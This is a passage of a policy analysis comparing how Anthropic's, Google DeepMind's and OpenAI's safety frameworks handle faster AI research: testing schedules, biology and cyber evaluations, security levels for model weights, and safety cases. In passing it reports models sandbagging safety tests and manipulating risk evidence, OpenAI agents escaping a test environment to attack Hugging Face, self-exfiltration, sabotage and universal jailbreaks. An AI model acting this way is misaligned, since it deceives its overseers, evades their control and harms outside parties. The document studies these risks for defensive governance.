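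OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also calls for evaluations before deployment. Under the framework, when OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. OpenAI could list a marked acceleration in AI research as one of those conditions for every biological and cyber justification. It would then have to review them all once research sped up, without changing any capability threshold.

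Testing scheduled around releases becomes more frequent when releases do, but it works less well when a company slows its releases while continuing research internally. This is roughly OpenAI's present position. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also says that it now evaluates models and safeguards at each of three stages (research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release) and requires a safety review before a model advances. This brings testing forward, which a cross-domain trigger needs. However, the evaluations OpenAI describes for the research stage mainly check whether a model behaves as intended, and a jump in biological skill would first appear at that stage.

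Anthropic is the only one of the three that promises reports on a schedule, with a Risk Report covering all of its released models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. These deadlines apply to publishing, not testing, so a report could rely partly on results several months old.

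The rules are narrower for models that Anthropic uses only internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed. A large gain in biological capabilities does not trigger this requirement. Whether a Risk Report has to cover an internal model also depends on those same two risks, so Anthropic could use a model with much stronger biological capabilities for months without having to publish anything about it.

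An advance in automated research can still lead indirectly to a biological assessment, but slowly. Once an internal model enters a Risk Report because of its research ability, Anthropic has to assess it against every threat in its table, including both of the biological and chemical ones. If Anthropic began using the model just after one report's cut-off date, the next report could appear about seven months later, after fourteen months' worth of progress at twice the normal pace. The 30-day analysis would come sooner, but Anthropic promises only that it will address the model's "relevant risks", and could decide that biology is not among them. Cyberattack is not in the table, so neither the Risk Report nor the 30-day analysis is guaranteed to assess it.

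### Why Anthropic chose to test less often

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between its rounds of tests from three months to six. It had just finished a round three days late, and wrote that the extra days had improved the evaluations and let its teams get more out of the model. It said it made the change "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model's best performance by using good prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

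Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The same review found that some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these gaps had led it to seriously underestimate its models. But an attacker with enough time would use both techniques, and a test that omits them may miss a threshold the model has already passed.

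Careful tests and more frequent, rushed tests can be compared by how much growth in effective compute each could leave undetected. Suppose a rushed test misses as much skill as a 3-fold gain in effective compute would add. At the 9-fold yearly rate, a careful test every six months leaves at most 3-fold growth undetected. A rushed test every three months leaves up to 1.7-fold growth between tests, multiplied by the 3-fold shortfall, or about 5.2-fold, so the careful schedule is better. At the 81-fold rate, the careful schedule leaves up to 9-fold growth undetected and the rushed one leaves the same amount (3 × 3), so the rushed schedule is better only at higher rates.

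Anthropic may therefore have been right to lengthen the interval in 2024 and still have reason to shorten it now. How much rushing lowers the quality of a test is unknown. Anthropic's account is good evidence that staff can run short of time, but weak evidence of how much this harms the testing, because it relies on the company's impression of one round and gives no scores from before and after the three extra days.

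If AI speeds up research, it can presumably also speed up testing by writing new tasks, running them and reading the transcripts. That would ease the staff shortage, but Anthropic warns that once research is automated, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might also be able to manipulate the evidence. It asks for very high standards of proof in that case. OpenAI has a research category for sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Running the same test more often would not help with manipulation or sandbagging, because a model that hides its ability in one test can do so again in the next.

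### Quick cyber tests and slow laboratory trials

OpenAI's framework separates tests that can keep pace with faster research from those that can't. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. When it needs more evidence, it orders slower investigations, such as wet laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI adopted this arrangement because it was releasing models more often, and it relies on periodic slower studies to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing.

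Quick tests work well for cyber skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over through a long chain of steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later a newer checkpoint (a saved version from later in development) completed it in 6 of 10, as the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). A developer that tested in April and then only every six months would still have been relying on the April figure in September.

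But ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. With 40 attempts each and the same observed success rates, chance would produce such a gap only about once in a hundred times. A developer that tests twice as often will learn little more if each round has too few attempts, so it should probably also run more attempts per round. For an automated test, the extra attempts require more computing power but not months of waiting.

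Cyber ranges can also saturate, as Anthropic's best tests of research ability did. People then have to design and build a harder range, and faster progress gives them less time to do it.

Biology also has quick tests. OpenAI has questions written by domain experts on five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. It also tests whether a model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. A developer could run all of these tests on every new checkpoint. But a model that answers questions about laboratory work correctly may still not help an untrained person do it, and the only way to find out is to have untrained people try the work in a laboratory with the model's help.

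*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants attempted tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers preregistered the study, and their main measure was how many participants completed the core sequence of tasks.

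Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

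The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Only about nine people across both groups completed the core sequence, so the researchers would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

The results came out in February 2026, about eight months after the first participants started. In eight months, effective compute grows about 4.3-fold at the 9-fold rate and nearly 19-fold at the 81-fold rate. A company running such a trial itself could see the results before publication, but the laboratory work would still take a summer.

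Negative results lose their value as models improve, because they apply only to the model tested, used in the way the testers used it. A trial that found little benefit from AI in the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about a model trained a year later, especially if progress doubled in between. If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, however, later and stronger models can very likely do it too, so there is little reason to check again.

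Anthropic's higher biological threshold needs a different trial from the lower one, which corresponds to novices making a known agent. Anthropic defines the higher threshold by a well-resourced team, with for example millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The model would have to let that team do what otherwise takes one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the resulting weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. To test this directly, a developer would need several expert teams for months at a time and a harmless project as hard as the dangerous one. This trial would be slower than the one with novices, and a developer is even less likely to be able to repeat it every quarter.

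For biology, a trigger should require more than running the same tests more often. The developer could run its automated tests on every major checkpoint and start a new laboratory study as soon as research speeds up, without waiting for a suspicious score on the automated tests. Between studies, it would have to assume that the real danger has grown along with the automated scores. That may well be too pessimistic, but the developer would have no newer laboratory evidence to support a milder assumption.

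### What a positive result should lead to

Finding a dangerous capability three months sooner helps only if the developer uses those months to respond, and the frameworks differ in what they require developers to do.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the automated results. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or order a slower investigation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. OpenAI cautions that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has one. It says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

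Google DeepMind must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before it releases a model that has reached the company's critical level in biology or cyberattack. To use such a model internally or develop it further, the company only has to secure the model weights. If it tested its unreleased models twice as often, a positive result would lead to tighter security but would not by itself slow the research. That is reasonable for misuse by outsiders, who can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. But it does nothing to delay the model's successors, which are the main concern when research is accelerating.

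Anthropic commits to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed the thresholds in its table and whether it meets the standards it recommends for them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the precautions are adequate. A positive test therefore leads to a published judgement, but doesn't set a deadline for stronger safeguards.

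More frequent tests also bring more false alarms. If each round has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a dangerous capability, a developer will have at least one false alarm in about 10% of years if it tests twice a year, and in about 46% if it tests monthly. A company that responded to every alarm with its strictest measures would soon want to test less. It makes more sense to respond to an alarm from a quick test with easy, reversible steps, such as limiting who inside the company can use the model, while taking longer to investigate whether the alarm was real.

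OpenAI followed roughly this order with Astra. In August 2026 it began strengthening its monitoring and security while its evidence about the model's cyber skill was still preliminary. Further evaluations then led it to rate the model Critical on 1 September. Cyber tests can settle the question that quickly, but a conclusive biology investigation could take most of a year, and the provisional measures would have to stay in place until it finished.

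The time it takes to build safeguards limits what testing can achieve. In the earlier example, stronger biological safeguards need nine months of work. If the developer tests every three months, it may learn of a warning sign three months late, so the sign has to appear twelve months before a model reaches the threshold. Tests would then have to detect the sign in a model with one-ninth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold at the 9-fold rate, or one eighty-first at the 81-fold rate. Monthly testing would raise the one eighty-first only to about one thirty-ninth, because nearly all of the delay comes from building the safeguards.

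No developer has shown that it can use a biological test to predict a model's capabilities that far ahead. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to give even a 6-fold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, but at the doubled pace even that may be too late. If research has sped up that much, the developer has to start building the next biological safeguards while its biological tests are still negative.

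## Raising safeguards in every domain at once

A developer that can't rely on its tests for early warning could raise its safeguards in every risk domain as soon as research speeds up. Better protection of the model weights is easy to justify because it guards against misuse in all domains. Deployment safeguards are harder to justify because they have to suit each domain, and tightening them before a model is dangerous there mostly gets in the way of people doing harmless work.

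### Protecting the weights and restricting users

A model's skills in virology, hacking and machine learning are all stored in the same weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets every skill. A developer therefore can't protect the model's biological knowledge from theft without protecting its other skills too. Google DeepMind notes that protection against theft and tampering generally helps with both misuse and the risks of automated research.

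Deployment safeguards depend on what users are trying to do. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that screen conversations for content related to chemical and biological weapons, and it exempts some trusted users. Classifiers suit biology because developers can define the dangerous questions fairly narrowly. In cybersecurity, a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from an engineer trying to fix it, so the user's identity matters more. OpenAI lists several ways to limit access to trusted people, including identity checks, usage caps, and reserving the strongest capabilities for vetted customers.

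Some of these safeguards work in every domain. A universal jailbreak gets a model to drop its refusals on any subject, so resistance to jailbreaks helps against hackers as well as would-be poisoners. Identity checks and monitoring staff can also serve several domains, and OpenAI expects most of its deployments to need few new safeguards. Domain knowledge doesn't transfer as easily, since a reviewer who can tell a vaccine protocol from a dangerous one may be no help in judging exploit code.

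### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5, with higher levels keeping out more capable attackers. RAND also suggests concrete measures for each level, but cautions that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google DeepMind therefore adopts only the goals behind each level. Two companies could both claim SL3 while using different controls, and an outsider couldn't verify their claims with a checklist.

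Google DeepMind uses three levels, one of which it defined itself:

- Level 2+ starts from RAND's level 2 and adds defences against insiders and against well-resourced attackers other than states. Examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock response to intrusions.
- Level 3 may add measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone, tougher infrastructure and barriers to moving data out.
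- Level 4 may also isolate the weights, strengthen data centre security and leave attackers fewer ways in.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic recommends level 5 at any threshold.

### What each developer asks for

Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for its critical capability levels in biology and cyber, level 3 for research acceleration and level 4 for full automation. It keeps biology at 2+ because the people who would gain most from a model's biological help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, since a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them. For full automation, Google DeepMind accepts that exceptional security may slow innovation substantially, but says the whole field must adopt it.

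Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security than these recommendations call for if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a research threshold or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. Safeguards may include limits on what the model can access, monitoring, and measures against large-scale misuse, but Google DeepMind doesn't require them for further development.

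Anthropic makes the broadest recommendation. At its research automation threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The argument should also cover malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. The developer also has to show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's level 4.

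This recommendation is in effect a cross-domain trigger. It applies to catastrophic harm in general, so it would cover cyberattacks, which have no row of their own in Anthropic's table. It would also raise the standard for biology. At the lower biological threshold, Anthropic recommends protection against individuals, small teams and opportunistic theft. Once AI automates research, the same developer would have to protect against state-backed users, whatever the model's biology score.

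But Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan at the research threshold is narrower. It will research "moonshot" security measures, meaning unconventional ways to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the principles it has published for its models. Such logs could expose theft or sabotage, but they would do little to stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen.

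Red-teaming, in which testers attack safeguards to find their weaknesses, is the part of the plan most closely related to misuse. Anthropic wants its internal red-teaming to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the same work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a similar goal from February 2026 for its chemical and biological classifiers, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

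That was five weeks before Anthropic declared that it had crossed the research threshold, so the crossing may have required little new work on this item. The comparison also covers only biology, so Anthropic would need a separate one to show that it can find the weak points in its cyber safeguards equally well.

OpenAI requires the least at its lower research level. For High self-improvement, its table of safeguards lists only security controls that meet its High standard. High biological and cyber capability also require misuse safeguards before external release, and cyber further requires the safeguards against misaligned behaviour mentioned earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, describes the biological and cyber requirements the same way, but qualifies the one on misalignment with "probably".

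OpenAI does not require misuse safeguards when a model reaches High in self-improvement, but describing its requirements as "security controls only" is slightly too strong. In a separate table of potential responses, it calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, including self-improvement. A general rule also requires it to sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a High threshold before deployment. The risk it describes at High self-improvement is that AI research may be starting to accelerate, and filtering users' questions would not address that risk.

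OpenAI doesn't place its High standard on RAND's scale. The standard includes round-the-clock incident response, which resembles Google DeepMind's level 2+, and requires more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, which is closer to level 3. OpenAI applies this one standard in all three categories, so a model that already has High biological capability needs no extra security when it reaches High self-improvement.

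| Developer and threshold | Protection of the weights | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Level 2+ | Acceptable remaining risk before external release |
| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | Level 3 | Acceptable remaining risk before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | Level 4, across the field | Same as for acceleration |
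| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons (recommendation) | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Strong enough for individuals and small teams |
| Anthropic, novel biological and chemical weapons (recommendation) | Roughly level 4 | Strong enough for well-resourced teams |
| Anthropic, research automation (recommendation) | Roughly level 4 | Strong enough for state-backed users and insiders |
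| OpenAI, High biology | High standard | High standard before external release |
| OpenAI, High cyber | High standard | High standard before external release |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | High standard | None specified |

### Does the danger depend on theft?

Google DeepMind argues for stronger security at its research thresholds because of the risk of theft. In May 2025 Anthropic took nearly the opposite view of its own lower threshold, the ability to automate entry-level research. It was mainly worried about sabotage from inside, and wrote that such dangers "generally do not depend on model weight theft". It therefore stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state.

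Both views are plausible for the level of ability each company had in mind. A model that does the work of a junior researcher would add little to a state laboratory that stole it, since the laboratory already employs many such researchers, but inside Anthropic the same model can edit the code that trains its successors. Google DeepMind's lower level applies only when AI progress has already accelerated substantially, and a model stolen at that point would be more valuable.

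Suppose a developer working at its old pace would need 12 months to get from a stolen model to the next biological threshold, and the thief has so little computing power that it would progress only half as fast. Without the model's help with the research, the thief would need 24 months. If the model doubled the thief's pace, it would need 12. The thief's new model would have none of the filters, monitoring or identity checks that the original developer had built for its own customers.

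This example's weak point is its assumption that anyone who obtains the weights also gets the speed-up. Google DeepMind doubts this at its lower research level, and treats that doubt as a reason against very costly security there. A developer could test the assumption by giving a separate team the weights but none of the developer's internal tools, and measuring how much faster the team worked. If most of the speed-up disappeared, that would support Anthropic's 2025 view, but if most of it remained, even partial automation would justify strong protection.

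A thief may also want a developer's research methods. Anthropic redacted METR's report for fear of handing others "a roadmap", according to McCandlish, whom ETV Bharat quotes. If it was right to do so, a developer should guard its research methods as closely as its models. That is difficult because an employee can memorise a method but not a set of weights. The sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025 are among the people most likely to know such methods.

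Anthropic has since moved closer to Google DeepMind. The research threshold in version 3.4 is more demanding than the one Anthropic was discussing in 2025, and the recommendation for that threshold covers theft by state-backed groups as well as malicious insiders. The two companies still disagree about models that speed up research without transforming it. For biological and cyber risk, Google DeepMind has the better argument, because theft puts a fast-improving line of models beyond the reach of every safeguard. Sabotage still needs its own precautions, since a misaligned system could weaken the defences against theft. Theft and sabotage also overlap, because a model that copied itself out of the company would in effect be stealing its own weights. Google DeepMind counts on its security measures to prevent this too.

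### Reasons to move in every domain together

The argument from shared weights is close to decisive for weight security, but only for the model that crossed the threshold. A developer may have an older model with strong biological skills and a newer one that is better at research. If it moves only the newer model to level 4, the older one stays at level 2+. A rule meant to protect every domain should therefore cover every model with dangerous skills, including unreleased ones.

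As AI gets better at hacking, existing security also becomes less adequate. According to OpenAI's description of the Critical cyber level, Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If criminals obtained a similar model, a group with modest resources could attack as effectively as a much stronger one. Google DeepMind's reason for keeping biology at level 2+ assumes that such groups are not skilled at theft. Faster AI research could undermine that assumption even if no model's biological skill had changed.

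Safeguards also take time to build, which is another reason to move early. Anthropic's red-teaming goal gives a rare indication of how long this work takes. The company set the goal on 19 February and reached it about seven and a half months later, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The work covered one improvement to one kind of safeguard, and Anthropic was only moderately confident at the start that it would succeed, because the goal involved unsolved research. If AI progress ran at twice its normal pace, models would make fifteen months of normal progress in those seven and a half months.

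Forecasts for separate domains are also unreliable. Suppose a developer believes that, within six months of crossing its research threshold, it has a 50% chance of reaching the next cyber threshold and a 20% chance of reaching the next biological one. If it prepares only for the cyber threshold, it has a 20% chance of reaching the biological one unprepared. Few people would accept those odds for a weapon comparable to COVID-19. The developer can't reduce this risk much by forecasting more carefully, because it has little experience of progress at the new speed.

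These arguments support building safeguards early, but not necessarily activating them early. A developer can build and test a stricter biological filter while users keep the existing one, then activate it within days if a test comes back positive.

### Costs of raising everything

Raising safeguards broadly takes substantial resources, even within one company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then raised security and monitoring across its research, at what it called "great cost and delays". It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed supply of computing power, that would leave about a sixth less for the work.

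Six weeks after the attack began, many workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

OpenAI's experience is the best available evidence on the burden of a broad increase in safeguards, but that increase covered many kinds of work, not every risk domain. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These checks would not catch an employee using an unfiltered model to plan a biological weapon. In November OpenAI described protections that vary by stage of development, relying mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on alignment and limits on the system as the model gains wider access. A company could strengthen all of these protections without changing its biological filters.

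When the danger is that research is moving too fast, a safeguard's drawbacks can also help by slowing it down. Monitoring that takes up computing power leaves less for building the next model, which gives testers a little more time. Blocking a hospital's question about a virus has no such benefit, because it doesn't slow the developer's research at all.

The harm to legitimate users can be large because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten out of a million conversations about biology are dangerous. One filter catches eight of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless conversations, or about 5,000. A stricter filter catches nine but wrongly blocks 2%, or about 20,000. The stricter filter therefore blocks about 15,000 more harmless conversations to stop one more dangerous one. This may be worth it for a model that could help create a pandemic, but if the model can't provide that kind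 of help, the stricter filter has almost no benefit.

In cybersecurity, blocking legitimate work can increase risk. An engineer who can't use a model to find a flaw may leave it unfixed for an attacker with a different model to exploit. Giving vetted users access reduces this problem, but large companies can prove who they are more easily than the volunteers who maintain much free software.

A company can also cross its research threshold, or come close, while its models remain fairly safe, as METR judged Anthropic's July models to be. If every such crossing brought stricter filters for biologists and security engineers, the company would have a strong commercial reason not to declare one.

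Doing everything at once can also delay the most urgent work. Suppose one team of specialists needs nine months for the cyber safeguards and another nine for the biological ones. If the team does cyber first, it finishes those safeguards after nine months and the biological ones after eighteen. If it splits its time equally, both sets take eighteen months, so the cyber safeguards are finished nine months later and the biological ones no sooner.

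The example assumes that the same people can do both jobs. This is roughly true for shared safeguards, such as jailbreak resistance and identity checks, but not for the expert judgement each domain needs. A sensible developer would therefore build the shared safeguards first and have separate experts prepare the rest in parallel. It would assign anyone who can move between domains to the threshold likely to be crossed first, which on current evidence is probably cyber.

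More staff would ease the problem. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay let it move people to security and monitoring, and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Still, it suggests that a company at its research threshold had plenty of useful security work left and could do more of it by reassigning staff.

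### If rivals do not follow

All of these precautions are less effective if other developers don't take them. Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

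The size of this effect depends on how many developers have crossed the threshold. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 34%. If one company reduces its own risk to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 28%. If all four do so, it falls to about 4%. A determined thief would choose the weakest target, so the benefit of acting alone is probably even smaller.

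But if only one company has crossed, the same improvement cuts the world's risk from 10% to 1%. Strong security is therefore most valuable just after the first crossing, when no other company has an equivalent model to steal. A leader that waits for its rivals before raising security misses this period. Misuse filters are also most valuable then, though their value also depends on what people can already get from other models. A strict biology filter on a company's best research model achieves little if a rival's weaker research model is just as good at biology and has no filter.

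### A model with an unchanged biology score

To compare the frameworks, suppose a developer decides that its newest unreleased model has crossed the research automation threshold. The model scores the same on biology as its predecessor. It can help a novice make a known biological weapon but can't replace a leading specialist in designing a new one, and the developer already applies the safeguards its framework calls for at that level. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 was a similar case.

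Google DeepMind would now recommend level 3 security for the weights, or level 4 if the model could fully automate research, but it could also decide that its existing security was adequate. It would need to review the risk and prepare a safety case before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use. Because the acceleration level depends on past use, the internal use that most needs review may already be under way. However, Google DeepMind says it may apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It would not have to change its biological filters, although it could add measures against large-scale misuse in response to the research threshold.

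At Anthropic, the Monday decision would trigger the commitments in the research row of its table. The company would have to make progress on security research, logging, alignment assessments and red-teaming, but the table sets no deadlines. It would keep or improve its existing biological protections, as it already promises to do. Under its recommendation for the whole industry, those protections should now withstand state-backed users. Anthropic would have to report publicly on whether it met that standard, but would not have to meet it immediately.

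OpenAI's response would depend on which level the model had reached. At High self-improvement, the model would need High-standard security, which it would already have because of its biological capability. OpenAI might also have to report on misalignment safeguards, but the model's biological capability would already require that. So for this model, the crossing might change nothing immediately. At Critical self-improvement, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That would reduce biological risk indirectly by delaying the model's successors.

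None of the three companies would have to tighten its biological filters on Monday, and on the evidence in this example, they would be right not to. The new model is no more useful to a weapon maker than its predecessor. If users already have the predecessor, a stricter filter on the new model would not take that capability away.

The more serious gap is in the work the developer has to start. It should strengthen security for every model with dangerous skills and for the research methods that produced the acceleration, since a thief could use both to cross the next biological threshold. It should also start building the filters and access checks for that threshold right away, but leave them off until tests or credible forecasts justify using them.

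Employees' access needs attention sooner than customers'. Google DeepMind currently considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insider misuse at its biological and cyber levels. Anthropic points out that internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products. When research accelerates, staff may be using a successor model with much better biological skills months before any customer does. The developer should therefore test each successor for those skills before giving staff broad access, and limit unfiltered versions to the few people whose work requires them.

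## Requiring a safety case

A developer that builds its next biological safeguards while its tests are still negative has to judge whether it will finish in time. It could set out that judgement in a safety case, as engineers already do for other risks in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all adopted some version of the idea, but the safety cases they describe mostly cover existing models, while much of the danger from faster research comes from later ones.

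### How a case is built

A safety case starts with a top claim that names the system, the harm and the setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". An argument that a model is safe for fifty employees to use on a sealed network doesn't show that it is safe for the public to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development (including training and fine-tuning), so a developer could need a safety case before it has anything to release.

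The top claim is supported by subclaims that should together be enough to make it true. Suppose the top claim is that releasing a model won't help novices make a known biological weapon. The developer might argue that its filter catches dangerous questions, that skilled testers could not reliably get round the filter, and that thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights. Each subclaim needs its own evidence, such as test results, red-teaming reports or security audits.

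A reviewer may find that the evidence for a subclaim is weak. But a case can also fail when every subclaim is true, because the developer has left something out. In this example, the developer has forgotten the trusted customers it exempts from the filter.

A good case also includes conditions under which it lapses. This one might lapse if someone finds a jailbreak that works on any subject, or if a new version of the model scores well above the one the developer tested. Without them, a developer could go on relying on the case long after the facts had changed.

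A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its system is safe. In ordinary testing, it looks for danger and goes ahead if it finds none. Uncertainty therefore counts against a developer that has to make a safety case. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from AI but could not rule out a large one. That result could be enough to go ahead under ordinary testing, but a developer making a safety case would have to explain why a large benefit would be acceptable, or add safeguards strong enough to keep the system safe even if the benefit were large.

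OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. An aircraft maker can load a wing until it breaks and expect the next wing of the same design to break in much the same way, but an AI developer's next model may have abilities that the last one lacked.

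### Anthropic's affirmative cases

Anthropic's 2024 policy used the term "affirmative case" for an argument that its models were sufficiently far from its capability thresholds. Anthropic required this argument in every domain, including biology, instead of relying on tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or be too cautious.

The 2024 and 2025 policies also required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed the research automation threshold. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the companies' policies, Anthropic had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Such a case would not have addressed the pace of research, which even a perfectly obedient model could speed up enough to halve the time to the next biological threshold.

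The policy did not require the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic wrote it because, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

This is a useful design for other domains. Deciding whether a model is clearly more capable than its predecessor is much easier than deciding whether it has crossed a threshold that nobody can measure well. A developer could use the same rule to decide when to write a safety case about biological or cyber risk, without first settling whether AI research had accelerated. The drawback is extra work, since the rule will cover some models that are nowhere near a threshold.

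Version 3.0 replaced the misalignment requirement with the industry-wide recommendation described earlier, that developers make strong arguments about outside users, insiders and the AI itself. The recommendation is broader than the requirement, but it binds Anthropic only in certain competitive situations, described in an appendix to the policy. In one, Anthropic has developed a model past the research threshold, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In another, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of its own, and must at least match their overall reduction of risk.

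Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 probably satisfies the first half of the first situation, since the company expected its coming models to cross the threshold. The second half is harder to satisfy because OpenAI is openly working towards its own automated researcher, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody will follow soon. Anthropic is also unlikely to have strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. If several companies approach the threshold together and none can see the others' safeguards, neither commitment applies.

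Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed lists of controls because it found lists "overly rigid" for capabilities that don't exist yet. It acknowledges that companies may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. That problem is worse for successor models, because there is less evidence to constrain the argument.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI ask for

Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an assessable argument showing how it has reduced the severe risks of a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. For its biology and cyberattack thresholds, it requires a safety case before releasing the model externally. For its AI research thresholds, it also requires one before high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

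The exemption for development is narrower than it sounds, because Google DeepMind lists automating machine learning research as an example of high-risk internal use. The company could train a successor without a safety case if people did the research, but it would need one before letting a model past the threshold automate that work. It requires less below the critical levels, where a model at the tracked level for stealth gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk but no safety case.

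In a safety case about misuse, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models already offer. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This argument from marginal risk (the risk one developer's model adds, given what others offer) is of little use for successor models, because a developer whose research has accelerated may be the first to build a model past the next biological threshold. No public model would then be comparable.

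OpenAI's September post puts the requirement at almost the opposite point. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. Their main topics are alignment training, containment and monitoring, all of which concern what the model itself might do during the run.

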